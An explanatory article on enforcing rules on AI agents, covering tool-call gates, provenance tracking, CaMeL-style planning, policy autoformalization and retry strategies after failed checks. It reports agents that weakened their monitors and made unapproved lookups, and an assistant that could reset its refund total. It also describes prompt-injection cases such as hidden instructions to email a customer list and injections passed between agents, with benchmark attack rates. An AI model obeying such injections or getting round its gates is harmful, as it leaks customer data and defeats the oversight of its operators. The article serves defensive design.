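The shop can be certain that nobody receives $200 or more in refunds in one day, though it can't be sure that its assistant never reveals a customer's identity. A refund is a tool call, so a gate can read the customer and the amount and stop the payment before it happens. The cap depends only on those fields and on amounts the shop records, so a fixed program can decide whether to allow the call.

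### Watching actions instead of predicting them

Amer and colleagues distinguish a guard from a *monitor*, which watches a program as it runs and can stop it before any action. A gate on tool calls is a kind of monitor. No guard can always tell from a program's text whether it will approve a $900 refund, but a monitor can wait and stop the program if it tries to.

The theorem on monitors covers policies on sequences of actions where no later action can undo a violation. An exact monitor for such a policy exists if and only if an algorithm can determine, for every finite sequence, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on certain actions meets this condition, because the algorithm only has to check whether the sequence contains one of them. The monitor can therefore prevent every banned action without stopping any program that never attempts one.

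Text is no easier to judge inside a tool call. If a policy forbids delivering a certain kind of message, the monitor has to classify each message before delivery, and it can't always do so correctly when the policy is undecidable. A gate on the shop's email tool can enforce a list of approved recipients exactly, but it can't check what the body reveals as reliably. When the recipient is another program, the shop can gate that program's actions instead.

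### Which rules a gate can enforce

The classic result on monitors comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which proved that a monitor that sees only what has happened so far can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules that something bad must never happen, where every violation occurs at a definite point and nothing afterwards can undo it. One example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to store only one value, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the program reads a file. While it is 1, the monitor blocks every attempt to send.

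A rule that every paying customer must eventually receive the service is not a safety property. The service could still arrive however long a customer has waited, so a monitor can never detect a violation. It can prevent the seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce a deadline measured in seconds, because it can't stop time from passing.

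A monitor can't exactly enforce rules about information flow either, for a different reason. A secret influenced an email if the email would have been different had the secret been different, and a single run can't show that. Schneider notes that monitors designed to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless runs.

Ray applies these ideas to agents whose actions cannot be undone. Suppose a gate can run a fixed set of yes-or-no checks that are always correct. It can block every violation without interfering with any permitted sequence of actions if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate stores enough information to determine which histories are still permitted. Such a gate blocks exactly the actions that would make the history forbidden.

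A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation fails the first condition. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may interrupt a sequence that would have followed the rule. Software that can hold a payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule. The shop could also require the confirmation before the payment, which an ordinary gate can enforce.

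### The cap and closure rules, call by call

The cap rule requires a running total for each customer and day, and the closure rule requires a list of closed accounts. A gate for both might look like this:

```python
def gate(call):
    key = (call.customer, trusted_date())
    if call.tool == "refund":
        if call.customer in closed or call.amount <= 0:
            return "block"
        if total[key] + call.amount >= 200:
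            return "block"
        total[key] += call.amount
    elif call.tool == "close_account":
        closed.add(call.customer)
    return "allow"
```

Suppose the assistant proposes these calls for Dana Reyes:

| Day | Proposed call | Total before | Account before | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Refund $120 | $0 | Open | Allow | $120 |
| Monday | Refund $60 | $120 | Open | Allow | $180 |
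| Monday | Refund $30 | $180 | Open | Block | $180 |
| Monday | Refund $15 | $180 | Open | Allow | $195 |
| Tuesday | Refund $90 | $0 | Open | Allow | $90 |
| Tuesday | Close account | $90 | Open | Allow | $90 |
| Tuesday | Refund $10 | $90 | Closed | Block | $90 |

The blocked $30 doesn't count toward the total, so the later $15 goes through. The gate starts a new total on Tuesday but keeps the list of closed accounts, so it blocks the final $10 even though the cap would allow it. The date has to come from a clock that the assistant can't set. The gate also has to reject negative amounts, because a "refund" of −$100 would lower the total and make room for more payments.

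Totals that only rise also make the rules easier to analyze in advance. The shop might want to know whether a new set of rules could ever block anything, since a mistake might make a rule useless. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. An algorithm exists for a more limited class, in which counters never go down and rules compare them only with fixed numbers. This class includes daily caps and bans after revocation.

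### Tracking where information came from

Enforcing a rule against leaking data by email requires a record of what might have influenced each email. PCAS, a system that its developers now call FORGE, keeps this record as a graph. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. A language model reads the whole conversation before it writes, so everything it writes depends on everything in that conversation.

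The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Datalog always reaches an answer when the number of facts is finite, so the gate always gets a verdict. The shop could write:

```prolog
untrusted(E) :- outside_document(E).
untrusted(E) :- depends_on(E, F), untrusted(F).
private(E)   :- customer_list(E).
private(E)   :- depends_on(E, F), private(F).
deny(A)      :- outside_email(A), untrusted(A), private(A).
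```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second line marks an event as untrusted if it depends on another untrusted event. The last line blocks an email to an outside address if both untrusted text and private data may have influenced it.

Suppose a supplier's document contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a certain address. The assistant reads the document, opens the list and tries to send the email. The graph records that both files could have influenced the email, so the gate blocks it without having to recognize the instruction as an attack. The gate would also block a harmless reply to the supplier that the assistant wrote after reading the same two files, because the graph can't show whether the list affected the reply.

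Palumbo and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, the benchmark of prompt injection attacks, with an agent based on GPT-4o. All the agents in this table also had the user's request repeated after each batch of tool results, a simple defense against injected instructions:

| Rules | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Check the source and purpose of each action | 0.9% | 62.5% |
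| Block important actions after any untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |

The second set of rules allows an action if the user asked for it and its target came from an acceptable source, even when the agent has read untrusted text. Slightly more attacks succeeded under these rules than under the strictest ones, but the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent merely attempts a forbidden call. Without those cases, the attack success rate was 0.2% under the second set of rules and 0.3% under the strictest. The remaining successful attacks affected only the agent's final reply, which the gate did not check.

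In another test, five specialized agents needed a supervisor's approval to look up drug labels in a US government database. They made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 trials without the gate and none with it. They reached the correct answer in every trial, with or without the gate. When the gate blocked a lookup, the agents usually requested approval and tried again.

The check takes a median of less than a millisecond. Retries after a block take longer because they require more calls to the model. In customer-service tests, the system increased the median running time by less than 7%, but in a small test of data theft with GPT-4.1 mini, it increased the time by 35% to 104%, depending on the rules. That test also shows that an instruction alone may achieve little. An agent whose prompt told it not to leak data sent secret files to the attacker in all five trials. With the gate in place, the same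 model never sent the files to the attacker and still completed the harmless task every time.

### Separating the plan from the data

PCAS allows a model to read untrusted text and then limits what the model can do. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the text away from the model that chooses the actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

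1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no access to tools. It stores that model's answer as a value that the planning model does not see.
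4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a shop employee asks the assistant to send Reyes a summary of a supplier's message. The plan might be:

```python
message = read_email(sender="supplier")
summary = ask_second_model("Summarize this", message)
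send_email(to="dana@example.com", body=summary)
```

A hidden instruction in the supplier's message can't add another email, because the plan was complete before any model read the message. This protects the control flow, meaning which actions happen and in what order. If the plan had taken Reyes's address from the message, the instruction could have changed the recipient. The labels guard against this, since a policy can block any email whose recipient came from an untrusted source. The instruction can still change the summary, and neither part of CaMeL ensures that the summary is true.

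In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, in teams of agents where one delegates work to others. They used only its separate planning, without any policies on labels. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of this improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the test even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to a model can do better.

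The few remaining attacks all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent received a summary containing a hidden instruction and put the summary in a request to a notification agent. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email to the attacker, even though both agents had followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent instructions and data separately and had the interpreter reject any instruction containing a tool's output. After these changes, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

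CaMeL makes agents less useful because the planning model has to write the whole program without seeing what the tools return. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Sending instructions and data separately lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The loss will probably continue to shrink as models get better at planning.

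CaMeL can also be slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a competing system, measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL on part of AgentDojo, compared with 6.3 seconds for an unprotected agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens on the median task.

The method suits some tools better than others. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unprotected leading models. A click is a structured call with two screen coordinates, but the same coordinates might log a user in or delete a file, depending on what the screen shows. A policy that checks only the coordinates can't distinguish the two. An attacker could also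 disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement without departing from the plan.

Software can check a complete plan for what will happen later, which an ordinary gate can't do. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every path it could take. It can then enforce, for example, a rule that every security ticket an agent opens must eventually be resolved or passed to a specialist. In a test with seven such rules and seven plans that each broke one of them, CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of the rules because CaMeL cannot express them, so the test illustrates a difference in the kinds of rules the two systems can enforce and doesn't measure how often such violations occur. An approved plan can still fail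 if a tool stops working halfway through.

### Gates that raised task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that a gate made an airline's customer-service agent more useful, although AgentDojo's results might suggest that a gate always makes an agent less useful. The airline's tools would carry out any properly formed request, even one that broke the airline's rules, such as a request to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

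The researchers added four gates, each a short program that compares a proposed change with the database. One checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation, and another prevents changes to the number of passengers. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try something else. GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% in a test of 250 attempts, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with 750. In tasks where a gate blocked something, the rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change in the other tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

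GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once, so the true gain could be close to zero. Gates help most when the tools enforce nothing. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already reject forbidden requests, the gates added little. Palumbo and colleagues saw a similar difference with three stronger models on the same benchmark. Their gate raised average success by 6.8 percentage points on the airline tasks and 1.1 on the retail tasks.

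Nearly all the improvement in Reddy and colleagues' test came from the cancellation gate, which blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. Another of the four gates was correct in only 5% of its blocks. Both are fixed programs that always return the same result for the same call and database. A gate can run exactly as coded and still block the wrong actions, because its code may not match the company's policy.

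### Should a language model take part in the decision?

Microsoft publishes a toolkit for controlling what agents do, and in March 2026 its developers decided to keep language models out of the final decision to allow or block an action. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), which records this choice, gives speed and consistency as the main reasons. Fixed rules take less than a millisecond, while a language model adds tens to hundreds of milliseconds, may give different verdicts on the same case, and may be unavailable when needed. Fixed rules are also easier to test and to explain to an auditor. Microsoft accepts that people or models must do any subtle reasoning about text elsewhere, for example when they write the rules or review recorded decisions.

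However, some rules, such as the shop's privacy rule, are about the text. Under Ray's theorem, the gate is exact only if the answers it relies on are correct. It can get the correct answer about whether an account has closed from the database, but it needs a judge that may be wrong to decide whether an email identifies another customer.

The strongest reason to exclude a judge from this decision is that it has to read text an attacker may have written, and that text can lead it to the wrong decision. Speed is a weak reason, because a delay of 200 milliseconds would matter to an agent that opens thousands of files, but hardly to one that has just spent several seconds writing an email. Consistency helps when investigating mistakes, but a judge that misreads the same email every time is no safer than one that misreads it occasionally.

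Ray also tested judges that could block a small agent's tool calls as it ran, using 949 attacks. A judge with 3 billion parameters reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A judge with 7 billion parameters blocked only 12% of calls and barely affected task completion, but 3.2% of attacks still succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance. Both models are far weaker than the judges a company could use now, so the test is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it is today.

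The shop doesn't need the judge if it accepts a stricter rule. The assistant knew about the nurse's lamp only because it had read another customer's record. A PCAS-style rule could block every email that depends on such a record, which would stop the sentence about the nurse without interpreting it. But it would also stop "Another customer reported the same fault", which identifies nobody. The assistant could still send some of these harmless emails if the shop gave it a tool that returns only the number of complaints about a product, because it wouldn't have to open other customers' records.

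Some systems combine fixed rules with a model. PCAS lets a Datalog rule call a classifier. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) takes uncertain facts, such as an 80% chance that a file is sensitive, and calculates the probability that an action breaks the policy. ToolFence compares each call with a list of actions and values prepared for the task. Calls that match go ahead at once, and a model reviews the others. With ToolFence, the agent took 1.63 times as long to run as it did without protection.

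The most important choice in such a combination is which decisions the judge can change. If the judge can approve calls that the fixed rules would reject, an attacker who deceives it gets past both. Its mistakes can't weaken the rules if it can only block calls they have allowed. In the shop, a refund must therefore pass the cap and closure rules whatever a judge concludes, and an email must pass both the recipient list and the privacy judge. Microsoft's policy is right for refunds, but for emails it would leave the shop with either the stricter rule or no check on the body.

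### What the guarantee assumes

A gate's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through it. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages covers only the listed ways to send one, and some ways may be hard to find. The assistant could get around the shop's cap if it could also issue gift cards through a tool that the gate doesn't check. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect when an agent opens a network connection without using the software they monitor.

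Tools that run arbitrary code are especially difficult. A gate that checks only the request to run a program has to predict what the program will do, which is the same problem a guard has with free-form output. The gate therefore has to check each payment or message when the program attempts it.

The agent must also be unable to alter the gate, its rules or its records. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them. If the shop's assistant could edit the day's refund total, it could reset the total to zero, and the gate would allow another $199 in refunds. The shop should therefore run the gate under a separate account and keep the payment password there, so that an assistant that bypassed the gate still couldn't pay anyone. PCAS can handle web requests this way, adding the password only after it approves them.

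## How does a rule written in plain language become a check that runs?

The cap and closure rules took only a few lines of code because they concern amounts and account states. Most company policies are prose that people wrote for other people, and somebody has to translate them before a gate can apply them. Suppose the shop's returns policy contains this sentence:

> Customers can get a refund on a damaged item if they report the damage within a reasonable time, unless the item was a final sale.

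A programmer can turn it into a check in four steps:

1. List the facts the rule depends on and give each one a type. Here they are two dates, for the delivery and the report, and a yes-or-no value for final sales.
2. Settle what the sentence leaves open. The shop's manager decides that "a reasonable time" means 30 days and that day 30 counts.
3. Write tests, which are example cases with the correct decisions.
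4. Write the rule in code, run the tests and add the rule to the gate on the refund tool.

```python
def damage_refund_allowed(delivered: date, reported: date,
                          final_sale: bool) -> bool:
    days = (reported - delivered).days
    return 0 <= days <= 30 and not final_sale
```

| Delivered | Reported | Final sale | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | July 1 | No | Allow |
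| June 1 | July 2 | No | Block |
| June 1 | June 5 | Yes | Block |

If the programmer typed `< 30` by mistake, the first test would fail, but no test can show that the manager should have chosen 60 days. Once the rule is running, the gate takes all three facts from the shop's records, so it doesn't have to interpret any language.

A real policy document may contain dozens of such sentences, so several research groups have language models do most of this work.

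### Gates from company documents

Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, present a system from IBM Research that writes gates before an agent goes into use:

1. A language model reads the policy document and lists the rules for each tool, with the passages that support them. An airline's rules on the 24-hour cancellation window, travel insurance and customer confirmation would all go with the cancellation tool.
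2. The model sets aside any rule that a program couldn't check before the call, and records the reason.
3. It writes examples of requests that follow or break each remaining rule. An expert can correct the rules and examples at this point.
4. A model turns the examples into tests, then writes and revises code until the code passes or the attempts run out.

The researchers tried this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. GPT-4o found 77% of the passages the researchers had matched to tools by hand, and 88% of the passages it chose were right. Adding irrelevant policies to the document lowered GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73.

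GPT-4.1 then wrote the code. Its gates passed an average of 82% of the hand-written tests for each tool when it worked from the researchers' list of rules, and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's list. For the worst tool, the figure was 54%. The gates failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, mostly because coding errors stopped them from finishing.

These imperfect gates still raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 tasks in which the customer asked for something forbidden. The share of tasks the agent handled correctly in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Having the agent reread the policy before each action, without the gates, raised that share only to 27.3%. These tasks provide little evidence of how often the gates would obstruct customers with permitted requests.

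The gates also can't act when the agent fails to make a call that the policy requires, such as a refund the customer is owed. The design lets a gate read the conversation, but *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that the public code does not, so a gate can't check whether a customer confirmed a cancellation. *PolicyGuard* has a language model read the policy and the dialogue before each important call. This model caught more violations than gates that check only a call's arguments, and it blocked calls about half as often.

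*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures the errors a model makes when it extracts rules. From a clause requiring the agent to authenticate the user before any action, a model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. This included the two lookup tools that perform the login, so no user could ever log in. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status, and others used arguments that the tool did not have.

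Software can catch such mistakes by comparing each rule with the tool definitions. Yu and colleagues' system repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer this way. A larger model made some of the same mistakes, with 6 of its 91 rules using a missing argument. With the corrected rules, the share of an agent's data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks.

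### Agent instructions in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing permissions. The shop's time limit might look like this in Cedar:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.days_since_delivery > 30 };
```

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a way to generate such rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and written policies. A program first builds a schema of the actions and fields that exist, then Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules. A verifier rejects rules that contain syntax errors, contradict each other, can never apply or mention anything outside the schema. If the model made up a field called `loyalty_tier`, the verifier would report the error and the model would try again, up to three times.

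The verifier can't detect that a well-formed rule is wrong. If the model wrote `< 30` instead of `> 30`, the gate would block customers who were prompt and pay those who were late, and the rule would still fit the schema. A second model therefore judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text, but it can make mistakes.

Mondl and colleagues tested the system on a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. The Cedar rules, some of which a model had copied from the earlier researchers' software, blocked 94% to 100% of the recorded runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

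Mondl and colleagues take these figures as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. But many of the runs were ordinary tasks, and the study did not measure how many blocks were correct or whether the agents could still do their work, so a gate that blocked every change would have scored 100%. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the user's confirmation before a change.

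### Translating an answer into logic

The shop may also want to check what its assistant tells customers about the returns policy. Suppose Dana Reyes writes, "My lamp wasn't a final sale. It arrived broken five weeks ago. Can I get a refund?" and the assistant answers "Yes."

Amazon sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. It became generally available in August 2025 with a promise of "mathematically rigorous guarantees", according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Before deployment, a language model translates the policy into typed variables and if-then rules. The service then checks each answer in two steps:

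1. Language models translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. Here the premises are `finalSale = false` and `daysSinceDelivery = 35`, and the conclusion is `refundAllowed = true`.
2. A solver, which is a program that works out whether logical statements can all be true together, compares them with the rules.

The result is "valid" if the conclusion follows from the premises and rules, "invalid" if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it depends on something nobody has mentioned. The assistant's answer is invalid because 35 days is over the limit. But if the models translated "five weeks" as 5, the solver would correctly find that a refund is allowed after 5 days and return "valid", even though the shop had misinformed Reyes.

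A solver is most useful when many conditions interact. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe a park with a low-season price, a discount for seniors, a fee for using the discount, a tax, and credits that cost less than their value but reduce the discount. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and a chatbot answers no. The visit costs $35.75 without credits but $35.34 with $15 of credits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer, but the solver found the cheaper option.

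The researchers, most of whom work at AWS, also tested the service on 563 answers to questions about written policies, checking each answer three times. They compared it with language models acting as judges:

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Amazon's checks, three translations that must agree | 1.8% | 14.9% |
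| Three model judges that must agree | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| One model judge with extended reasoning | 8.8% | 55.0% |

An and colleagues emphasize soundness, which they define as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. With three translations, 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4%. The researchers acknowledge that more cautious checks score higher on this measure. A check that approved nothing would score 100%. If the shop withheld every answer the service didn't approve, the miss rate would be 1.8% and the false-block rate 85.1%.

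These results show at most a small advantage for logic over a judge. If the shop used the judge with extended reasoning and accepted a random 27% of its approvals, it would pass the same 14.9% of correct answers and 2.4% of the wrong ones, with a soundness of 99.2%. The difference between 1.8% and 2.4% is about three decisions. The service does have the advantage of listing the rules behind each verdict, so an auditor can check the reasoning.

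The service also checks only what its variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The result may be "valid" if no variable records whether a note is genuine. Similarly, the shop's check would accept Reyes's statement that the lamp wasn't a final sale. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

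*PolicyLLM* describes a system that translates policies into decision graphs. Each point in the graph is a question, such as whether an item was a final sale, and the answer determines the next question. A solver called Z3 checks the graph before use. Such a solver can find, for example, two paths that give opposite verdicts on the same case. The system then applies the graph to a model's outputs and records each decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

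On a test of policy compliance, the system had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.77, the best of ten methods, but it missed more than a quarter of what it should have found. On a separate test, it made no unsupported claims, while other methods had rates of 0.20 to 0.55. Its developers say this result applies to one benchmark and is not a guarantee for systems in use.

### Where the errors remain

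The solver and the gate always give the same result for the same input, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the translations:

| Step | Check on a tool call | Check on a prose answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the policy | Once, before deployment, with possible errors | Once, before deployment, with possible errors |
| Obtain the facts | From the call's fields and trusted records | By translating every answer, with possible errors |
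| Apply the rules | Exact | Exact |

The machine-checked gate from Sankar and colleagues let through no forbidden calls, but it has the same limitation because its guarantee applies only to the formal version of the policy. According to the review by Dantas and colleagues, translation is the weakest step across the field. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though newer models may well do better.

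Repeating the translation catches some errors. Amazon's service has three models translate each answer and uses a solver to test whether the translations mean the same thing. This reduced wrong approvals from 4.8% to 1.8%, but it also eliminated nearly half of the correct approvals. As with running a judge several times, repetition doesn't help when all the models mistranslate a sentence in the same way, or when the translated policy they rely on is wrong.

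Disagreement between translations can also reveal, before deployment, that the original text has two readings. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses repeated translation to find ambiguities in requirements for medical devices. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, the method identifies the step that went wrong and tries to repair it.

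People have to settle the ambiguities that these methods find. An and colleagues describe an airline policy that offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. The policy also begins with a general rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The automatic translation didn't link the exceptions to the general rule, so it produced rules that contradicted each other about passengers whom the airline hadn't allowed to board.

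After several hours of human corrections, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers about this policy, up from 11. It approved none of the 18 wrong answers, down from 2. The test was small, and the people making the corrections had already used about two-thirds of its questions. With no misses in 18 trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence.

Reviewing formal rules is difficult too. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to cloud access policies. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when they had a tool that described in plain terms which requests each policy allowed. AWS similarly offers reviewers a simple English version of its rules, which it produces from fixed templates so that no model can introduce new errors.

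Tests check the translation against specific cases, and they are most useful when someone other than the translator writes them. If a model translates "within 30 days" into code that excludes day 30, any test it writes will probably contain the same mistake, and the code will pass. A solver can generate unusual combinations of facts for a person to judge, such as a final-sale item that arrived broken on the day of a price change.

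### What happens to "reasonable"

The manager replaced "a reasonable time" with 30 days, which made the rule exact but also changed it. A customer who spent five weeks in the hospital might have had a reasonable excuse for missing that deadline. In the Cedar rules, a requirement to keep searches of medical records narrow similarly became a ban on requesting more than 50 results at once. The ban blocks a justified search for 51 records but allows a search for 50 irrelevant ones.

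Another option is to leave the vague rule out. Four of the eight sections of the medical policy produced no Cedar rules because they concerned things like how the agent presents itself and discusses clinical reasoning. The translation also omitted a rule against pasting whole patient records into a reply. The agent is still supposed to follow these rules, but the gate doesn't check them, so an operator needs a list of them, like the one the IBM system provides.

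A third option is to keep the vague term and have a judge decide only that part. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, translate a policy into a program in which small language models answer narrow questions and ordinary code combines the answers. They report higher average accuracy than several other ways of using models to apply policies. The shop could write:

```python
allowed = (not final_sale and 0 <= days <= 90
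    and (days <= 30
         or judge("Is there a good reason for the delay?", complaint)))
```

The judge may be wrong about what counts as a good reason, and a customer may invent one. But the judge only decides cases between day 31 and day 90, so an invented reason can't produce a refund on a final sale or after a year.

### Rules that are too strict

People who write policies for high-risk settings tend to make them too restrictive. Mondl and colleagues report from their field testing that when the generated rules are too narrow, agents become much less useful and developers turn the protection off entirely. They give no figures for how often this happens.

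A sensible rule can obstruct ordinary work. *NOMOS* describes a banking test in which a rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. The rule stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

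Yu and colleagues look for such rules by replaying conversations recorded before the gate existed. One early rule would have refused 95.9% of calls to one tool in conversations where the agent had completed its task correctly. The shop could test its 30-day limit on last year's refunds the same way. If the limit would have blocked 400 refunds that employees had approved, the manager could read some of those cases and adjust the rule before it affects customers.

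## What should happen when a check fails?

A blocked reply or refund leaves the customer waiting, so the software has to do something else. It has six main options, and the right one depends on whether the output has the wrong format or may break a policy.

| Response | After a format error | After a suspected policy violation |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Usually the best first step, with a limit on attempts | Once or twice at most, since each attempt gives a violation another chance to pass |
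| Repair one field | If code can work out the right value | If a trusted record supplies the value |
| Redact | Rarely useful, because the schema may require the missing text | For exact copies of known data, such as a phone number |
| Send a fixed reply | When the retries run out | For most blocked replies |
| Ask a person | If the same record keeps failing | For costly actions and uncertain cases |
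| Stop | If the task can't continue without the record | After repeated blocks, or when the check can't run |

### Repairing or replacing an output

Repair suits errors that have only one plausible correction. If the reason comes back as "wrong Item", code can change the capital letter, and if the amount comes back as "$60", code can remove the dollar sign. Code shouldn't fill in a missing reason, because a guess would hide the error. A gate also shouldn't cut a $900 refund to the $79.99 that Dana Reyes has left under the cap, because nobody has decided that the shop owes Reyes that amount.

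*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a broader kind of repair from control engineering. A monitor estimates whether each proposed action would keep the system safe, and if not, the software substitutes an action from a fallback policy. For a blocked refund, the fallback could be a call that opens a case for a supervisor. Ray adds that the replacement must itself be permitted, given everything the agent has already done. Replacing actions can make a gate less disruptive, but Ray proves that it doesn't let the gate enforce any additional policies.

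Redaction works poorly when several clues together identify someone. Deleting "nurse" from the reply to Reyes would leave "two doors down from you", which still points to the neighbor. Deleting the whole sentence would work. Any repaired or redacted output has to go through all the checks again.

A fixed reply, such as "Sorry about the lamp. A colleague will write to you today", doesn't need a judge to check it, because someone approved the wording in advance. But the application has to detect the block before it can send the fixed reply. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error, but a blocked reply arrives as a normal response with a field marked "content_filter", sometimes with part of the text. An application that ignores the field could show the customer an incomplete letter, and if the reply was streaming, the customer has already read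 the beginning.

### Retrying after an exact check and after a guard

Suppose each attempt at a refund record has probability *p* of breaking the schema, independently of the others. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is *p*ᵏ, so with a 10% failure rate, all three of three attempts fail in 1 of 1,000 cases. An exact validator rejects every invalid record, however many attempts the model makes.

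Format failures aren't always independent from one attempt to the next. If the record is too long for the output limit, every attempt will fail, so the software has to change something before retrying. Retrying a tool call can also repeat an action that already succeeded. If the payment tool times out, the first payment may have gone through, so each refund needs a unique number that the payment service will accept only once. In the medical runs that Mondl and colleagues replayed, a rule against agents repeating a write fired 173 times.

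With a fallible guard, each attempt has three possible outcomes. Let *v* be the probability that the model writes a violation, *b* the guard's miss rate and *a* its false-block rate:

- A violation passes with probability *vb*.
- A permitted reply passes with probability (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*).
- Otherwise the guard blocks the reply, and the model tries again.

If the software retries until something passes, then:

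P(customer receives a violation) = *vb* / [*vb* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *a*)]

For an exact check, *b* is zero, so the result is zero for any *v* below 1. For a guard with a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the customer receives a violation | *v* = 5% | *v* = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0% | 18% |
| Up to three attempts | 1.2% | 41% |
| Retry until something passes | 1.2% | 67% |

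The guard is no less accurate on later attempts. In the right-hand column, two-thirds of the replies that pass are violations even with one attempt, but 73% of the time nothing passes. Retrying replaces those harmless failures with more chances for a violation to pass. *C-SafeGen* (2026) proves a related result for its method of filtering replies: the delivered text follows the model's original probabilities, restricted to the texts the guard passes. Those texts include the violations the guard misses.

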